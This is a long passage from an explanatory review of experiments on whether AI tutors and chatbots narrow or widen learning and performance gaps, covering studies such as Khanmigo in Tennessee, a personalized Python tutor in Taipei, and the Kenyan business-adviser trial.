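Students with lower grades were about as likely to use AI as the rest, so the lowest quarter does not seem to have missed out by avoiding it. Knowledge of the topic cannot explain much either, since the students rated their prior knowledge at 1.5 out of 10 on average and answered 30 percent of the baseline questions correctly. Contractor and Reyes therefore compared people who knew similarly little about the subject but differed in general academic ability. Their results and those of Lehmann and colleagues are in the same direction, but only the Python experiments divided students by knowledge of the subject, and even there the division was not clear-cut.

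In the same paper, access to AI made students 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to get at least 40 or 60 percent of the answers right, but it hardly changed the share who got 80 percent or more. Contractor and Reyes compare this with workplace studies in which gains went mostly to the lower half of performers. The workplace researchers, however, identified weak performers beforehand. At Middlebury, low scores could have become rarer even if the students with the weakest records didn't improve. For example, a student with an excellent SAT score who had never heard of carbon capture might have got 40 percent without AI and 60 percent with it.

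### Who uses AI to learn

If students who know more are also more likely to use AI as a tutor, giving everyone the same chatbot could widen the gap. Contractor and Reyes used a language model to label students' chat logs. Of the students who used AI, 49 percent mainly asked it to explain things ("augmentation", or complementary use), and 32 percent had it do the work ("automation", or substitutive use). Another 8 percent did both, and the rest chatted only about other matters.

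| Effect compared with the control group, in SD | Augmentation users | Automation users |
|---|---|---|
| Essay quality, AI available | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Test in the same session, no AI | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Essay quality a week later, no AI | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Test a week later, no AI | 0.29 | 0.19 |

Automation users handed in much better essays while they had ChatGPT, and an AI detector attributed 54 percent of their text to AI. A week later, their unaided essays were no better than the control group's. The contrast was smaller on the tests, where automation users scored higher than the control group both times, though their lead after a week could be chance. They evidently still learned something about the topic when ChatGPT drafted their essays, perhaps from the draft or the introductory reading.

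Other studies that Contractor and Reyes cite found outright losses in learning. Strömberg and colleagues (2026) found that AI raised homework marks but lowered exam results, mostly among students who finished their homework suspiciously fast and did very well on it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, and those who used an AI assistant scored substantially worse on a later unaided test.

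None of this shows that weaker students are the ones who hand over their work to AI. Jingwei Yi and colleagues examined the link between students' prior knowledge and how they use AI in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*. They taught 237 students game theory and 81 students Python, in sessions of about 100 minutes. Two-thirds of each group could use GPT-4o until the exam. None of the students had studied the subject before, so the pre-test covered the prerequisites, which were mathematics for game theory and general programming for Python.

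Yi and colleagues read the chat logs from the assignment and classified how each student had used AI. In the Python course, 28 of the 54 students with access mostly copied answers, and 21 mostly tried the problem first or checked what the AI told them. In game theory, where GPT-4o made more mistakes, 24 of 158 students mainly caught and corrected its errors. The researchers counted trying first, checking and correcting as active use. Students who used AI actively did better in the exam and tended to have more prior knowledge. In game theory, each step up from low to middle to high prior knowledge was associated with a 16-point higher chance of active use, and the association in Python was also positive.

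The exam results support the widening case much less. In Python, the benefit of having AI grew by about 1.05 exam points with each step up in prior knowledge. In game theory, which had almost three times as many students, it grew by 0.03 points, effectively zero. Neither figure is statistically significant, and the researchers also found no significant difference when they grouped students by university rank. Among students with AI access, differences in how they used it accounted for 19 percent of the link between prior knowledge and exam scores in game theory and 32 percent in Python. Most of the better prepared students' advantage therefore had other sources, including the fact that they would have scored higher even without AI.

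Anand and Idan found that gains were not significantly related to prior knowledge (p = 0.2), which counts against widening. Participants learned about language models for at least three hours a day over three days, using either the free version of ChatGPT or textbooks, videos and other conventional resources. The study lasted far longer than a laboratory session, and its pre-test covered the subject itself. But a non-significant result does not prove that prior knowledge makes no difference, and the design may have helped the novices keep up. Some novices with ChatGPT received a roadmap of the topics, an extra hour a day or permission to study together, while the advanced participants received no such help. Everyone could bring a page of notes to the exam.

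Prior knowledge may matter less than skills that often accompany it. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) cites a small study of computer-science students by Prather and colleagues (2024), in which the benefit of AI seemed to depend on metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Students who don't notice they are confused may take the AI's answer and move on instead of asking about the step that confused them. The paper adds that the field lacks research on whole universities, which could show whether such differences add up to a wider gap.

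### Do weaker students understand less?

A student can write working code or recall a definition without grasping the idea behind it. Hiebert and Lefevre (1986) distinguished *procedural* knowledge of steps from *conceptual* knowledge of principles and how they relate. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) uses this distinction to describe a risk with chatbots. Because chatbots supply the steps and a polished explanation together, students may repeat the explanation without absorbing it and believe they understand it. If students with low prior knowledge did this more often than their peers, AI could widen the gap in conceptual understanding while scores on a simpler test stayed level.

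Evidence that students overestimate what they learn with AI is mixed. In the 2024 version of their paper, Lehmann and colleagues report that subjects with access to AI rated their learning about half a point higher on a five-point scale than subjects without it who had improved by the same amount. At Middlebury, students with and without AI rated their knowledge of the topic almost identically after the session, although those with AI had done better on the test. Neither comparison separates students by prior knowledge.

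The main experiments also do not isolate conceptual understanding. Lehmann and colleagues say their measure does not distinguish it from factual understanding. Their post-test requires working code, which a person can write either by understanding how an if-statement works or by remembering the pattern from an exercise. As a check, they also calculated the share of questions each participant solved, counting only topics that the participant had covered in the lesson. Each request for an explanation was associated with a share about 4 percentage points higher, and each request for a solution with a share about 2 points lower. This confirms that people who asked for explanations retained more of the lesson, but it does not show whether the knowledge they retained was conceptual or factual.

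Contractor and Reyes asked both factual and conceptual questions and combined the answers into one score. They also had students write essays analysing how ideas relate, which is a closer test of conceptual understanding. A week after the session, students who had been allowed to use AI wrote unaided essays that scored 0.30 SD higher for style and clarity and 0.26 SD higher for relevance to the question. Their scores for accuracy and use of evidence, which are better measures of whether a student understands gene editing, were also higher, but by amounts that could be due to chance.

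*From Intuition to Understanding* (2025) describes an experiment in which students discussed physics with an AI acting as a fellow student. Each pre-test question matched a post-test question on the same concept, so the researchers could track each student's progress concept by concept. Experts also judged how well the AI had explained each concept. Students did about equally well on the matching post-test question whether the AI had explained the concept clearly or had got it wrong. The paper suggests that thinking a problem through in discussion mattered more than the explanation itself. If so, the gap may widen less because beginners struggle to spot the AI's mistakes than because they are ready to let it think for them.

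## The case that the design of the tutor decides

In the experiments that suggest AI widens learning gaps, students had a general-purpose chatbot that would write the essay or solve the exercise on request. A tool built to teach could refuse to do the exercise. Students with low prior knowledge might then benefit most, because they get stuck most often and are least able to work out the answer from a textbook.

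AI tutors are modelled on human tutoring. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) notes that the best one-to-one programmes raise scores by a third of a standard deviation or more, but often cost several thousand dollars per student a year. Software has long been the cheap substitute. Older tutoring programs chose from prewritten replies and, according to Brookings' *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*, struggled with questions outside their planned paths. A language model can answer questions that students phrase in their own words.

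The strongest argument for narrowing is that a tutor can fit practice to each student. A teacher usually sets the whole class the same problems, pitched at the student in the middle. Strong students get through them anyway, while beginners get stuck. A tutor that gives each student a problem just within reach, and a hint when that fails, removes an obstacle that mainly held back the beginners, so they should gain more. There is also evidence that limiting the AI's help matters for learning in general. When Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students GPT-4, unrestricted access lowered their later unaided exam scores, but a version limited to tutoring did not.

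### How a guarded tutor works

A *guarded tutor* is an AI tutor set up to give hints and explanations but hold back full answers. It usually runs on the same model as an ordinary chatbot, but its developers give it different standing instructions and put different software around it.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python tutor that ran on GPT-4o. Each time a student asked something, the software sent the model the question, the current problem and a correct solution, so the model did not have to work out the answer itself. Its instructions were to keep replies short, never give direct answers or full code, and find out whether the student had misunderstood the problem or only the rules of Python.

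In one exchange from the course, a student has to write code that checks whether a number is odd and asks how to solve it. The tutor asks what the student has tried. The student has no idea and wants a hint, so the tutor mentions the remainder after division. The student asks whether an if-statement would help, and the tutor says it would. When the student asks for the answer outright, the tutor again asks what the student has tried.

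The software also runs the student's code on a set of test cases, shows which ones failed, and opens the next problem only after a correct solution. Students could not copy and paste, so they would have had to retype the exercise to use ChatGPT in another window.

Some platforms require more than one correct answer before pupils can move on. NUMI, a mathematics website for pupils aged about 11 to 14, has a *mastery rule* that requires three in a row. A pupil who gets the tutor to reveal a step still has to solve the next question alone. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned more than 6,000 pupils in Tennessee to use NUMI with or without its guarded tutor, and with or without the mastery rule. On the first exercise, pupils with the tutor completed about one fewer question, but they were more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake.

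A week later, all pupils took a short test. Among pupils under the mastery rule, those who had used the tutor scored about three percentage points higher on the question that matched the first exercise, though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The mastery rule without the tutor produced no clear gain. Because both groups used the same website, the comparison isolates the effect of the AI better than most school trials do. However, the result is an average across pupils and does not show whether the tutor widened or narrowed the gap between them.

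### Choosing problems to fit the student

The most direct evidence for narrowing comes from the Python course, which Chung and colleagues ran for five months in 2025 at ten high schools in Taipei. Every student had the same video lectures and guarded tutor, but the order of the practice problems differed. Half the students got a fixed sequence from easy to hard in each of the ten modules, and an algorithm chose the problems for the other half.

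To choose problems well, the algorithm must estimate what a student knows. Chung and colleagues had a language model read the successive versions of a student's code and count the serious attempts, ignoring those that only fixed a typo or changed the spacing. They also used the quality of the student's conversations with the tutor. Older systems recorded only whether an answer was right, which would have revealed little here because students had to get each problem right before continuing and seldom did so on the first try. The algorithm used these signals to estimate where the student had started, how fast the student was learning and how good the student could become. It then simulated many possible sequences of problems, gave the student the first problem of the most promising one, and updated its estimates after each solution.

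Students took the final exam on paper, without digital devices, so it measures unaided performance. Among the 770 students in the main analysis, those who had personalized problems scored 0.15 SD higher than those who did not. The difference was 0.215 SD among beginners (p = 0.012) and 0.008 SD among students with prior Python skill (p = 0.941).

The direct test of whether the two effects differ matters more, because one effect can be significant and the other not even when there is no real difference between them. This test uses a regression that adjusts for school, grades and other background. Under the fixed sequence, students with prior skill were 0.414 SD ahead of beginners. Personalization reduced this lead by 0.249 SD, to about 0.17, though the evidence for the reduction is only suggestive (p = 0.066).

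Chung and colleagues also had no pre-test of Python. They grouped students by how they rated their own level in a survey question after the introductory module, so the groups could reflect confidence as well as knowledge. The estimated gains were larger at less selective schools too (0.173 SD against 0.039), but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.328).

Both groups had an AI tutor, so the trial doesn't show whether students, including beginners, would have learned more or less in a class without one. The trial found that changing one part of an AI course can help beginners without changing how much other students learn.

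Time seems to be the main reason for the gain. Students in both groups completed about the same number of problems, but The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, reports that they practiced for about an hour per module with personalized problems and half an hour or less without them. In the researchers' analysis, the extra time accounted for nearly all of the gain. However, they could not randomly assign effort, so part of that link may exist because more motivated students both practiced longer and learned more.

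The algorithm also gave students harder problems on average, so difficulty alone may explain the result. Chung and colleagues argue against this by citing their pilot study, in which some students received problems of random difficulty. Harder problems were associated with better exam results only for students who already knew some Python. If difficulty alone had caused the later result, experienced students should have gained the most. The pilot analysis is weak evidence because it has only 28 students and many adjustments.

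The researchers also tried three teaching styles for the chatbot. One had students put the problem in their own words, another drilled them with immediate feedback, and the third acted as a study companion. Exam scores did not differ noticeably between them. In this course at least, the choice of problems mattered more than the chatbot's teaching style.

### A chatbot that asks the questions

A 2024 preprint supports narrowing with a different design. College-age adults read passages from the ACT, a US admission test, and answered comprehension questions. They tried four AI aids: a *Socratic* chatbot that asked them questions about a passage after they had read it, an outline with headings, a summary that replaced the passage, and a chatbot that answered any questions they chose to ask.

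The Socratic chatbot helped weaker readers but seemed to make stronger readers do slightly worse. The researchers suspect it distracted people who had already understood the text. The optional chatbot produced no consistent pattern, perhaps because few participants used it seriously.

The researchers first divided participants by their score on a single passage read without AI. This can cause regression to the mean, so they divided them again by their scores on college admission tests from one to five years earlier. Weaker readers still gained from the Socratic chatbot, but the losses among stronger readers were not always significant. Even the weaker group tended to have admission scores above the national average. The researchers also grouped people by reading ability rather than subject knowledge, and tested them on the passage they had just discussed, not on what they could do alone later.

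An experiment with more conventional studying also found larger gains among students who knew less, but it undermines the idea that restrictions on the tutor explain those gains. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports on 334 university students who prepared for an exam that paid them for good results. One group had only a textbook, another could also use an AI tutor throughout, and a third could use the tutor only after a period of reading alone. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD on average. According to a research blog's summary, *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, the gains were concentrated among students who initially knew less about the subject and among those with better self-control, such as a lower tendency to procrastinate.

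Fischer and colleagues report that students with unrestricted access to the tutor scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to wait. The students who waited sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor became available, while the others asked shorter questions as they went along. The result shows that a restriction that seems good for learning can make a tutor less useful, but it isn't evidence against guarded tutors, which hold back answers rather than make students wait.

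### Khanmigo in Tennessee

Khanmigo is the best-known guarded tutor. Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free online lessons and exercises, launched it in 2023 using GPT-4. It gives pupils hints and questions instead of solutions. Oreopoulos and Low tested it for two school years, from 2024 to 2026, in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee.

The trial took place in remedial mathematics sessions, which pupils below grade level attend in small groups. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The software used each pupil's latest test scores to choose exercises at the right level. The other grades kept their usual sessions, which in 14 of the 18 schools already included practice software without a conversational AI.

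Pupils in the chosen grades gained 1.3 national percentile ranks more per term than the others. The effect over a school year was about 0.06 SD. It was 0.02 SD in the first year, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.08 SD in the second. Oreopoulos and Low also estimate an effect of 0.14 SD for pupils who took part for the whole second year. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, treats 0.14 SD as the figure to remember. That estimate is likely to be too high if pupils who left the sessions kept some of their gains, because it is calculated as if the entire effect came from those still attending.

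It is doubtful that the tutor produced these gains. An earlier study of Khan Academy without AI found similar returns for each hour of practice, and the pupils in Tennessee made little use of Khanmigo. Although 96 percent sent it at least one message, the median pupil used it on only a third of practice days and in 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Oreopoulos and Low classified the messages:

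| What the pupil sent to Khanmigo | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of its questions | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A minimal reply such as "idk", or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

Chalkbeat, an education news site, quotes Oreopoulos as saying that a keen student could use Khanmigo well but "most students don't use it that way". Stanford SCALE's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* reports that many students at other schools do not engage with AI tutors either, and that adding human oversight raises their engagement but not their achievement.

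The effect did not vary detectably with earlier scores. For each additional standard deviation in a pupil's score at the start of term, the estimated effect was 0.013 SD larger, with a margin of error from about −0.07 to 0.09, so a modest difference in either direction could have gone undetected. Nearly all the pupils had qualified for remedial help at some point, so the trial compared weak pupils with somewhat less weak ones and provides little evidence about how Khanmigo would affect the top of a class.

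The programme probably narrowed a gap because weaker pupils received it. Pupils in these sessions started about 0.67 SD below the average for their schools. An extra 0.06 SD a year would close roughly a tenth of that gap, provided their stronger classmates did not get the same software. If everyone had it, the gap might not close at all. Oreopoulos and Low cite earlier research on Khan Academy in which weaker pupils gained less from each hour of practice.

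### A university tutor that hardly anyone used

The result that seems to count most heavily against course tutors comes from the University of Maryland, in Liu, Sweet and colleagues' *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance and Engagement*. In the autumn of 2025, they randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add an AI assistant to their course websites. The 30 instructors' courses had 2,379 students in all and ranged from the sciences to the humanities. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on materials that the instructor selected.

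Among sections of the same course, access to the AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD and online participation, such as in discussions, quizzes and assignments, by 0.90 SD. Across all courses, including those that the researchers could match only with a similar course, grades fell by 0.29 SD, which was only marginally significant. The abstract of the October 2026 version, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gives only the larger of the two grade estimates.

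The estimated losses were more than twice as large among first-generation students, whose parents did not complete a university degree. This suggests a widening gap by parental education, which is not a measure of students' prior knowledge. Liu and colleagues report otherwise limited evidence that effects differed between groups. Students with the weakest high-school grades tended to use the assistant more than those with better grades, though not all of these differences were significant.

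In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) disputes the paper's main finding. Bartanen points out that only about 15 percent of the students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40 percent of those used it for just one session. Most of the use came from one or two science and technology courses. Bartanen would expect so little use to have no effect on grades, and considers many of the paper's claims unsupported or wrong.

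Some arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose that 15 percent of students used the assistant in the same-course sections too, and that only those students lost marks. To lower the average by 0.37 SD, they would have had to lose about 2.5 SD each, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom. A loss that large is not credible for a tool that many opened only once. So either access also affected students who never used the assistant, or something else caused the fall.

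Liu and colleagues point to the wider AI environment at the university and beyond. An official assistant might, for example, make students more comfortable using ChatGPT for coursework, but that effect would come from permission rather than tutoring. A simpler possibility is that the instructors differed. The researchers used course grades instead of a common exam, so with 15 instructors in each group, a few strict graders or a few who rely less on online quizzes could shift the averages.

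The assistant also did little tutoring. By default it answered questions directly. Instructors could switch on a mode that guided students towards the answer, but only two had it on at the end of term. About 74 percent of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1 percent were for feedback on the student's own work. The trial is therefore poor evidence against guarded tutors, though it strongly supports the view that offering students a tool does not get them to use it.

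*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) contrasts Liu's Maryland study with another of Liu's studies, on Goblins, a mathematics tutor that about 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona had access to. Pupils could talk aloud with a cartoon version of their teacher, and teachers assigned the problems. Half the pupils solved at least two problems a week, and they scored 0.11 SD higher at the end of the year than similar pupils who used the tutor less or not at all. Liu did not assign pupils at random, so those who practised more may simply have been more motivated. Use was still much higher than in Maryland, and the teachers' assignments may be the reason.

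### Supervised tutoring in Nigeria and Britain

Two trials with adults nearby had better average results. In Edo State, Nigeria, first-year senior secondary students practised English with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, after school for six weeks. Potkalitsky reports in *What Are We Buying When We Buy an AI Tutor?* that their English scores rose by 0.23 SD. De Simone and colleagues, who evaluated the programme for the World Bank, found that students at all levels of initial performance benefited, but those who started out ahead benefited more, so the programme may have widened the gap even though it helped weak students.

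*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. When a pupil's answer revealed a misconception, a chat opened with a tutor. In some sessions a human tutor wrote the messages, and in others LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, drafted them and a human tutor checked each one before it was sent. Pupils in the LearnLM sessions did at least as well as the others, and they were more likely to solve a problem on the next topic (66 percent against 61). The trial compared two kinds of tutoring, both with an expert in charge, so it shows that AI can save a tutor's time but not that it can close a learning gap.

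Tutor CoPilot takes supervision further by suggesting replies to a human tutor during an online mathematics lesson, without talking to the student. Students whose tutors had it were 4 percentage points more likely to master the topic. Among students of less experienced tutors, the gain was about 9 points. That brought their results close to those of students with top-rated tutors, according to AI Directory's *Studies find AI tutoring helps best with human tutors*. Tutors with access to it asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers.

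This repeats the workplace pattern, in which novices catch up with experts while they have the AI. Here the novices and experts are tutors, so the learning gap between students would narrow only if those with low prior knowledge were more likely to have a weak tutor. That may well be true in some schools, but it is a separate question.

### What the narrowing results share

Three of these experiments suggest larger gains for students who started behind, but withholding answers does not explain why they gained more. In Taipei, the tutor withheld answers from both groups, so withholding them cannot account for the difference between the groups. Khanmigo also withholds answers, but its effect did not vary detectably with students' earlier scores.

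| Experiment | Who decides when help or practice comes | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues, Python problems | The software chooses each problem | Beginners (p = 0.066 for the difference) |
| Socratic chatbot, reading | The chatbot asks, and everyone must use it | Weaker readers |
| Fischer and colleagues, exam preparation | The student | Students with less initial knowledge |
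| Oreopoulos and Low, Khanmigo | The software chooses exercises, but the pupil usually has to ask for help | No detectable difference |

A more promising explanation is that the tool takes the first step. The Python students did not have to know which problem they needed, and the readers did not have to think of a question. Someone new to a subject often can't do either. This explanation fits a study of logic students from before generative AI, listed by Chung and colleagues, in which choosing problems for students had a significant benefit only for those with low knowledge.

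The exam-preparation experiment does not fit this explanation, because its students chose when to ask for help and those who knew less at the start still gained more. But they were adults preparing for a paid exam, and those with good self-control did best. The Khanmigo results fit only partly. Khanmigo matched exercises to each pupil, but so did much of the software used in the comparison grades, and all the pupils were already behind.

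Having the tool start the conversation may not be enough, either. In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically soon after an exercise loaded, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it. Pupils can ignore an open chat window, whereas the Python students could not skip the problem in front of them, nor the readers the Socratic chatbot's questions.

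## Whether AI levels performance in all kinds of work

The contrast with classrooms where AI widens gaps depends on AI narrowing gaps at work, which it usually has so far. Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, list ten recent experiments that compared AI's effects on stronger and weaker performers. The gap narrowed in seven, including the four original workplace studies and studies of ad copywriting, legal work and taxi driving. It widened in the other three, on investment analysis, running a small business and debating. Two large studies of programmers, neither on the list, also suggest that more experienced people benefit more from AI.

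### Advice that the user has to judge

The strongest evidence that AI widens performance gaps comes from Kenya. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 640 small business owners an AI business adviser built on GPT-4. The experiment lasted five months and measured revenues and profits, so good advice affected the results only if it made the owner money.

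The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the AI assistant had no detectable effect on average. It made owners whose businesses had been doing badly perform nearly 10 percent worse, and may have made those whose businesses had been doing well perform over 15 percent better. The two effects differ by more than 0.20 SD. Regression to the mean cannot explain this difference, because it would have brought the two groups closer together.

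Stronger and weaker owners differed in which of the chatbot's suggestions they chose to carry out. The weaker owners do not seem to have asked worse questions or received worse advice. A chatbot might suggest cutting prices, advertising or stocking something new, any of which could suit one shop and ruin another. Weaker businesses may also have had less money to carry out the suggestions well, so poor judgement may not be the whole explanation.

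In *When GenAI increases inequality*, Roldán-Monés (2024) tested ChatGPT in a debating competition with 142 undergraduates at two Spanish universities in the spring of 2023. Everyone debated the first round without AI. A randomly chosen half then got 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and could use it for the remaining rounds. The others could use only the ordinary internet. Students had 45 minutes to prepare three debates on questions such as whether the state should set housing prices. In each debate, they spoke for three minutes, then took two minutes to answer their opponent and conclude. Three judges who knew nothing about the experiment scored each recording out of 50.

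ChatGPT raised scores by 0.15 SD on average, which could easily be chance in a sample of this size. Students with merit scholarships averaged 33.75 points with ChatGPT and 30.2 without it, a gain of 11.8 percent. The other students gained 1.5 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the scholarship result is based on only about nine students with ChatGPT and twelve without. Roldán-Monés also divided students by their first-round scores and again found a gain only in the higher-scoring half, but reports that gain as 0.47 SD in one place and 0.8 SD in another.

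The judges' marks for separate aspects of the debates suggest why. ChatGPT helped students without scholarships present their position more clearly but did not significantly improve the credibility of their evidence, while scholarship holders improved a great deal on credibility. A speaker can use a clear structure from ChatGPT unchanged, but has to know which evidence to leave out, because language models sometimes invent references.

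### Programmers

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) studied 160,097 programmers who contributed Python code to public projects on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. To estimate how much of the code came from AI, they trained a classifier on pairs of functions, which are short, self-contained pieces of code. A human programmer wrote one function in each pair. To produce the other, one language model described the human's function in English and another wrote new code from the description. By the end of 2024, the classifier attributed 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States to AI.

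The researchers then compared the same American programmers' output at different times, measured in commits, the sets of changes a programmer saves to a project. An increase in AI use from zero to 29 percent was associated with 3.6 percent more commits overall and 6.2 percent more among senior programmers. Early-career programmers showed no significant gain, even though newcomers used AI for 37 percent of their code and the most experienced programmers for 27 percent. In the 2025 version of the paper, Daniotti and colleagues had expected newcomers' heavier use to narrow the gap, other things being equal.

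Programmers chose when to use AI, so something else, such as a new project, may have led them both to use AI more and to write more code. Daniotti and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 version that their design is "not optimized for identifying causal effects". They also counted commits without judging how good the code was.

These results seem to contradict the randomized trials of coding assistants in which junior developers gained most. Part of the explanation may be that the trials measured the effect of having access to an assistant, while Daniotti and colleagues estimated the effect of a given amount of use. Greater use would therefore not have raised their estimate of the juniors' gain, but it may have raised the gain in the trials. Mert Demirer, one of the trial researchers, attributes some of the juniors' larger gain to their greater use of the assistant, according to MIT Sloan.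 Both results could be right if juniors gain less from each use but use AI more often. The trials are better evidence of what happens when a company gives everyone the tool.

The other study of programmers uses Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which the country's data-protection authority imposed on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted later that month. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the ban and four after it. They classed users as experienced if they had opened their accounts before 2017.

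Less experienced Italians became more productive after the ChatGPT ban, although it should have hurt them most if ChatGPT had been helping beginners most. Their chance of producing something on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points, compared with an average of 23 percent, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Experienced users' output hardly changed, although they resolved fewer of the problems that people had reported in their projects. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives p = 0.07 for the difference between the two groups in daily output and p = 0.02 for the difference in accepted changes. Cruces and colleagues say the ban widened the gap in favour of experienced users, but Kreitmeir and Raschky's estimates suggest that the gap narrowed.

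Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that they were slow to correct. They cite a study in which 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong and users overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time. They also think ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction. Some Italians got around the ban, and other AI tools remained available, so the study probably understates the effect of losing ChatGPT. But the beginners' improvement peaked two days after the ban, and a week of data is too little to tell whether they would have benefited from a longer one.

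### Experience and ability

The studies that found larger gains for stronger performers define "stronger" in different ways.

| Study | Who counts as stronger | What this measures |
|---|---|---|
| Otis and colleagues | Owners whose businesses were doing well beforehand | Past results |
| Roldán-Monés | Students with merit scholarships | Academic ability |
| Roldán-Monés, second analysis | Students in the top half of the first debating round | Skill at the task |
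| Daniotti and colleagues | Programmers with more years on GitHub | Experience |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky | Programmers who joined GitHub before 2017 | Experience |

Experience is different from ability, since someone can program badly for ten years. The age of a GitHub account is only a rough measure of either. A new account may belong to a gifted programmer, or to someone who learned to program long before opening it. Account age may still partly reflect ability if weaker programmers tend to give up. A business's past results depend on its location and luck as well as the owner.

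These definitions do not explain why the results differ from those of the levelling studies, because each type of measure has produced both levelling and widening. Noy and Zhang graded professionals on a first task and found levelling, whereas Roldán-Monés scored students on a first debate and found widening. New support agents gained more than experienced ones, but new programmers on GitHub did not. At Alibaba, the agents with the worst past ratings improved most, while in Kenya the businesses with the worst past results did worse. None of the four studies that found widening tested what people knew, so they provide only indirect evidence about prior knowledge.

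### Answers that people can use unchanged

A better explanation is what people have to do with the AI's output. Many of the professionals in Noy and Zhang's experiment submitted ChatGPT's text unedited. Copying was even more common in Cruces and colleagues' experiment in Argentina, where 64 percent of the people who used the assistant pasted its full text into their final answer (70 percent of the less educated and 60 percent of the more educated). People who paste in a good answer get roughly the AI's score, however well they could have written themselves.

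The more educated participants in Argentina also gave the assistant more detailed instructions on how to reason, and more often combined its text with their own. Cruces and colleagues think these habits explain part of the small gap that remained. Skill may therefore still matter, even in a task that favours levelling, when people do more than copy the assistant's text.

Roldán-Monés suggests that weaker performers catch up when the answer can be copied, and that stronger performers benefit more when it cannot. The Kenyan results fit this well, since business owners have to put advice into practice themselves. The results for programmers fit less well, because programmers can paste code and often find out quickly if it fails to run. But code that runs can still do the wrong thing or clash with the rest of a large project. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that senior programmers are quicker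 to interpret AI-generated code and spot its mistakes, though they did not test this.

Customer support is a harder case, because agents had to choose which suggestions to send and the weaker agents still gained most. But their assistant was trained on their best colleagues' chats, and they got quick feedback from customers. The Kenyan owners used a general adviser that had little information about their businesses beyond what they gave it, and they might have waited weeks to see whether a change had worked. The need for judgement may therefore widen gaps mainly when the AI's output is often unsuitable and the user finds out late.

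### A model with two tasks

Benzell and Myers offer an explanation that does not depend on how complex the work is. In their model, a job consists of two tasks, and each worker has a fixed level of skill at each. In the simplest version, a worker's output is the square root of the two skills multiplied together:

**output = √(skill at task 1 × skill at task 2)**

Because the formula multiplies a worker's skills at the two tasks, being good at one is worth more to a worker who is also good at the other. Workers hand a task to the AI only if it can do the task better than they can, and its skill level then replaces theirs in the formula.

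Suppose a job consists of research and judgement, with invented numbers for skill and output. The stronger worker has a skill of 16 at research and 9 at judgement, and so produces √(16 × 9) = 12. The weaker worker has a skill of 4 at each, and so produces √(4 × 4) = 4. An AI then becomes available that can do research but cannot judge.

| AI's skill at research | Weaker worker's output | Stronger worker's output | Gap |
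|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 9 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 16 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 36 | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| 100 | 20 | 30 | 10 |

At first only the weaker worker has a reason to use the AI, and the gap falls from 8 to 4. Once the AI's skill passes 16, both workers use it and their research is equally good. The stronger worker still has better judgement, and good judgement produces more when the research behind it is better. The gap therefore grows again and ends up larger than without AI. Benzell and Myers report in the 2026 version of their paper that inequality falls and then rises in many of the cases they study.

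Benzell and Myers measure the gap as a difference in output. If they measured it as a ratio, the gap in this example would narrow and never widen again. The stronger worker produces three times as much as the weaker one without AI, but only one and a half times as much once the AI's skill reaches 16, and that ratio stays the same however good the AI becomes.

The early narrowing happens because the stronger worker is better at both tasks, so the two skills are positively correlated. Suppose instead that the stronger worker has 4 at research and 36 at judgement, while the weaker worker has 16 at research and 1 at judgement. They still produce 12 and 4, but now the skills are negatively correlated. An AI with a research skill of 9 helps only the stronger worker, whose output rises to 18, and the gap widens from 8 to 14. An AI with a judgement skill of 9 would help only the weaker worker, whose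 output would rise to 12, closing the gap. If the AI's judgement improved further, the weaker worker would overtake the stronger one. A study that measured only the size of the gap could then find no change in inequality even though the workers had swapped places.

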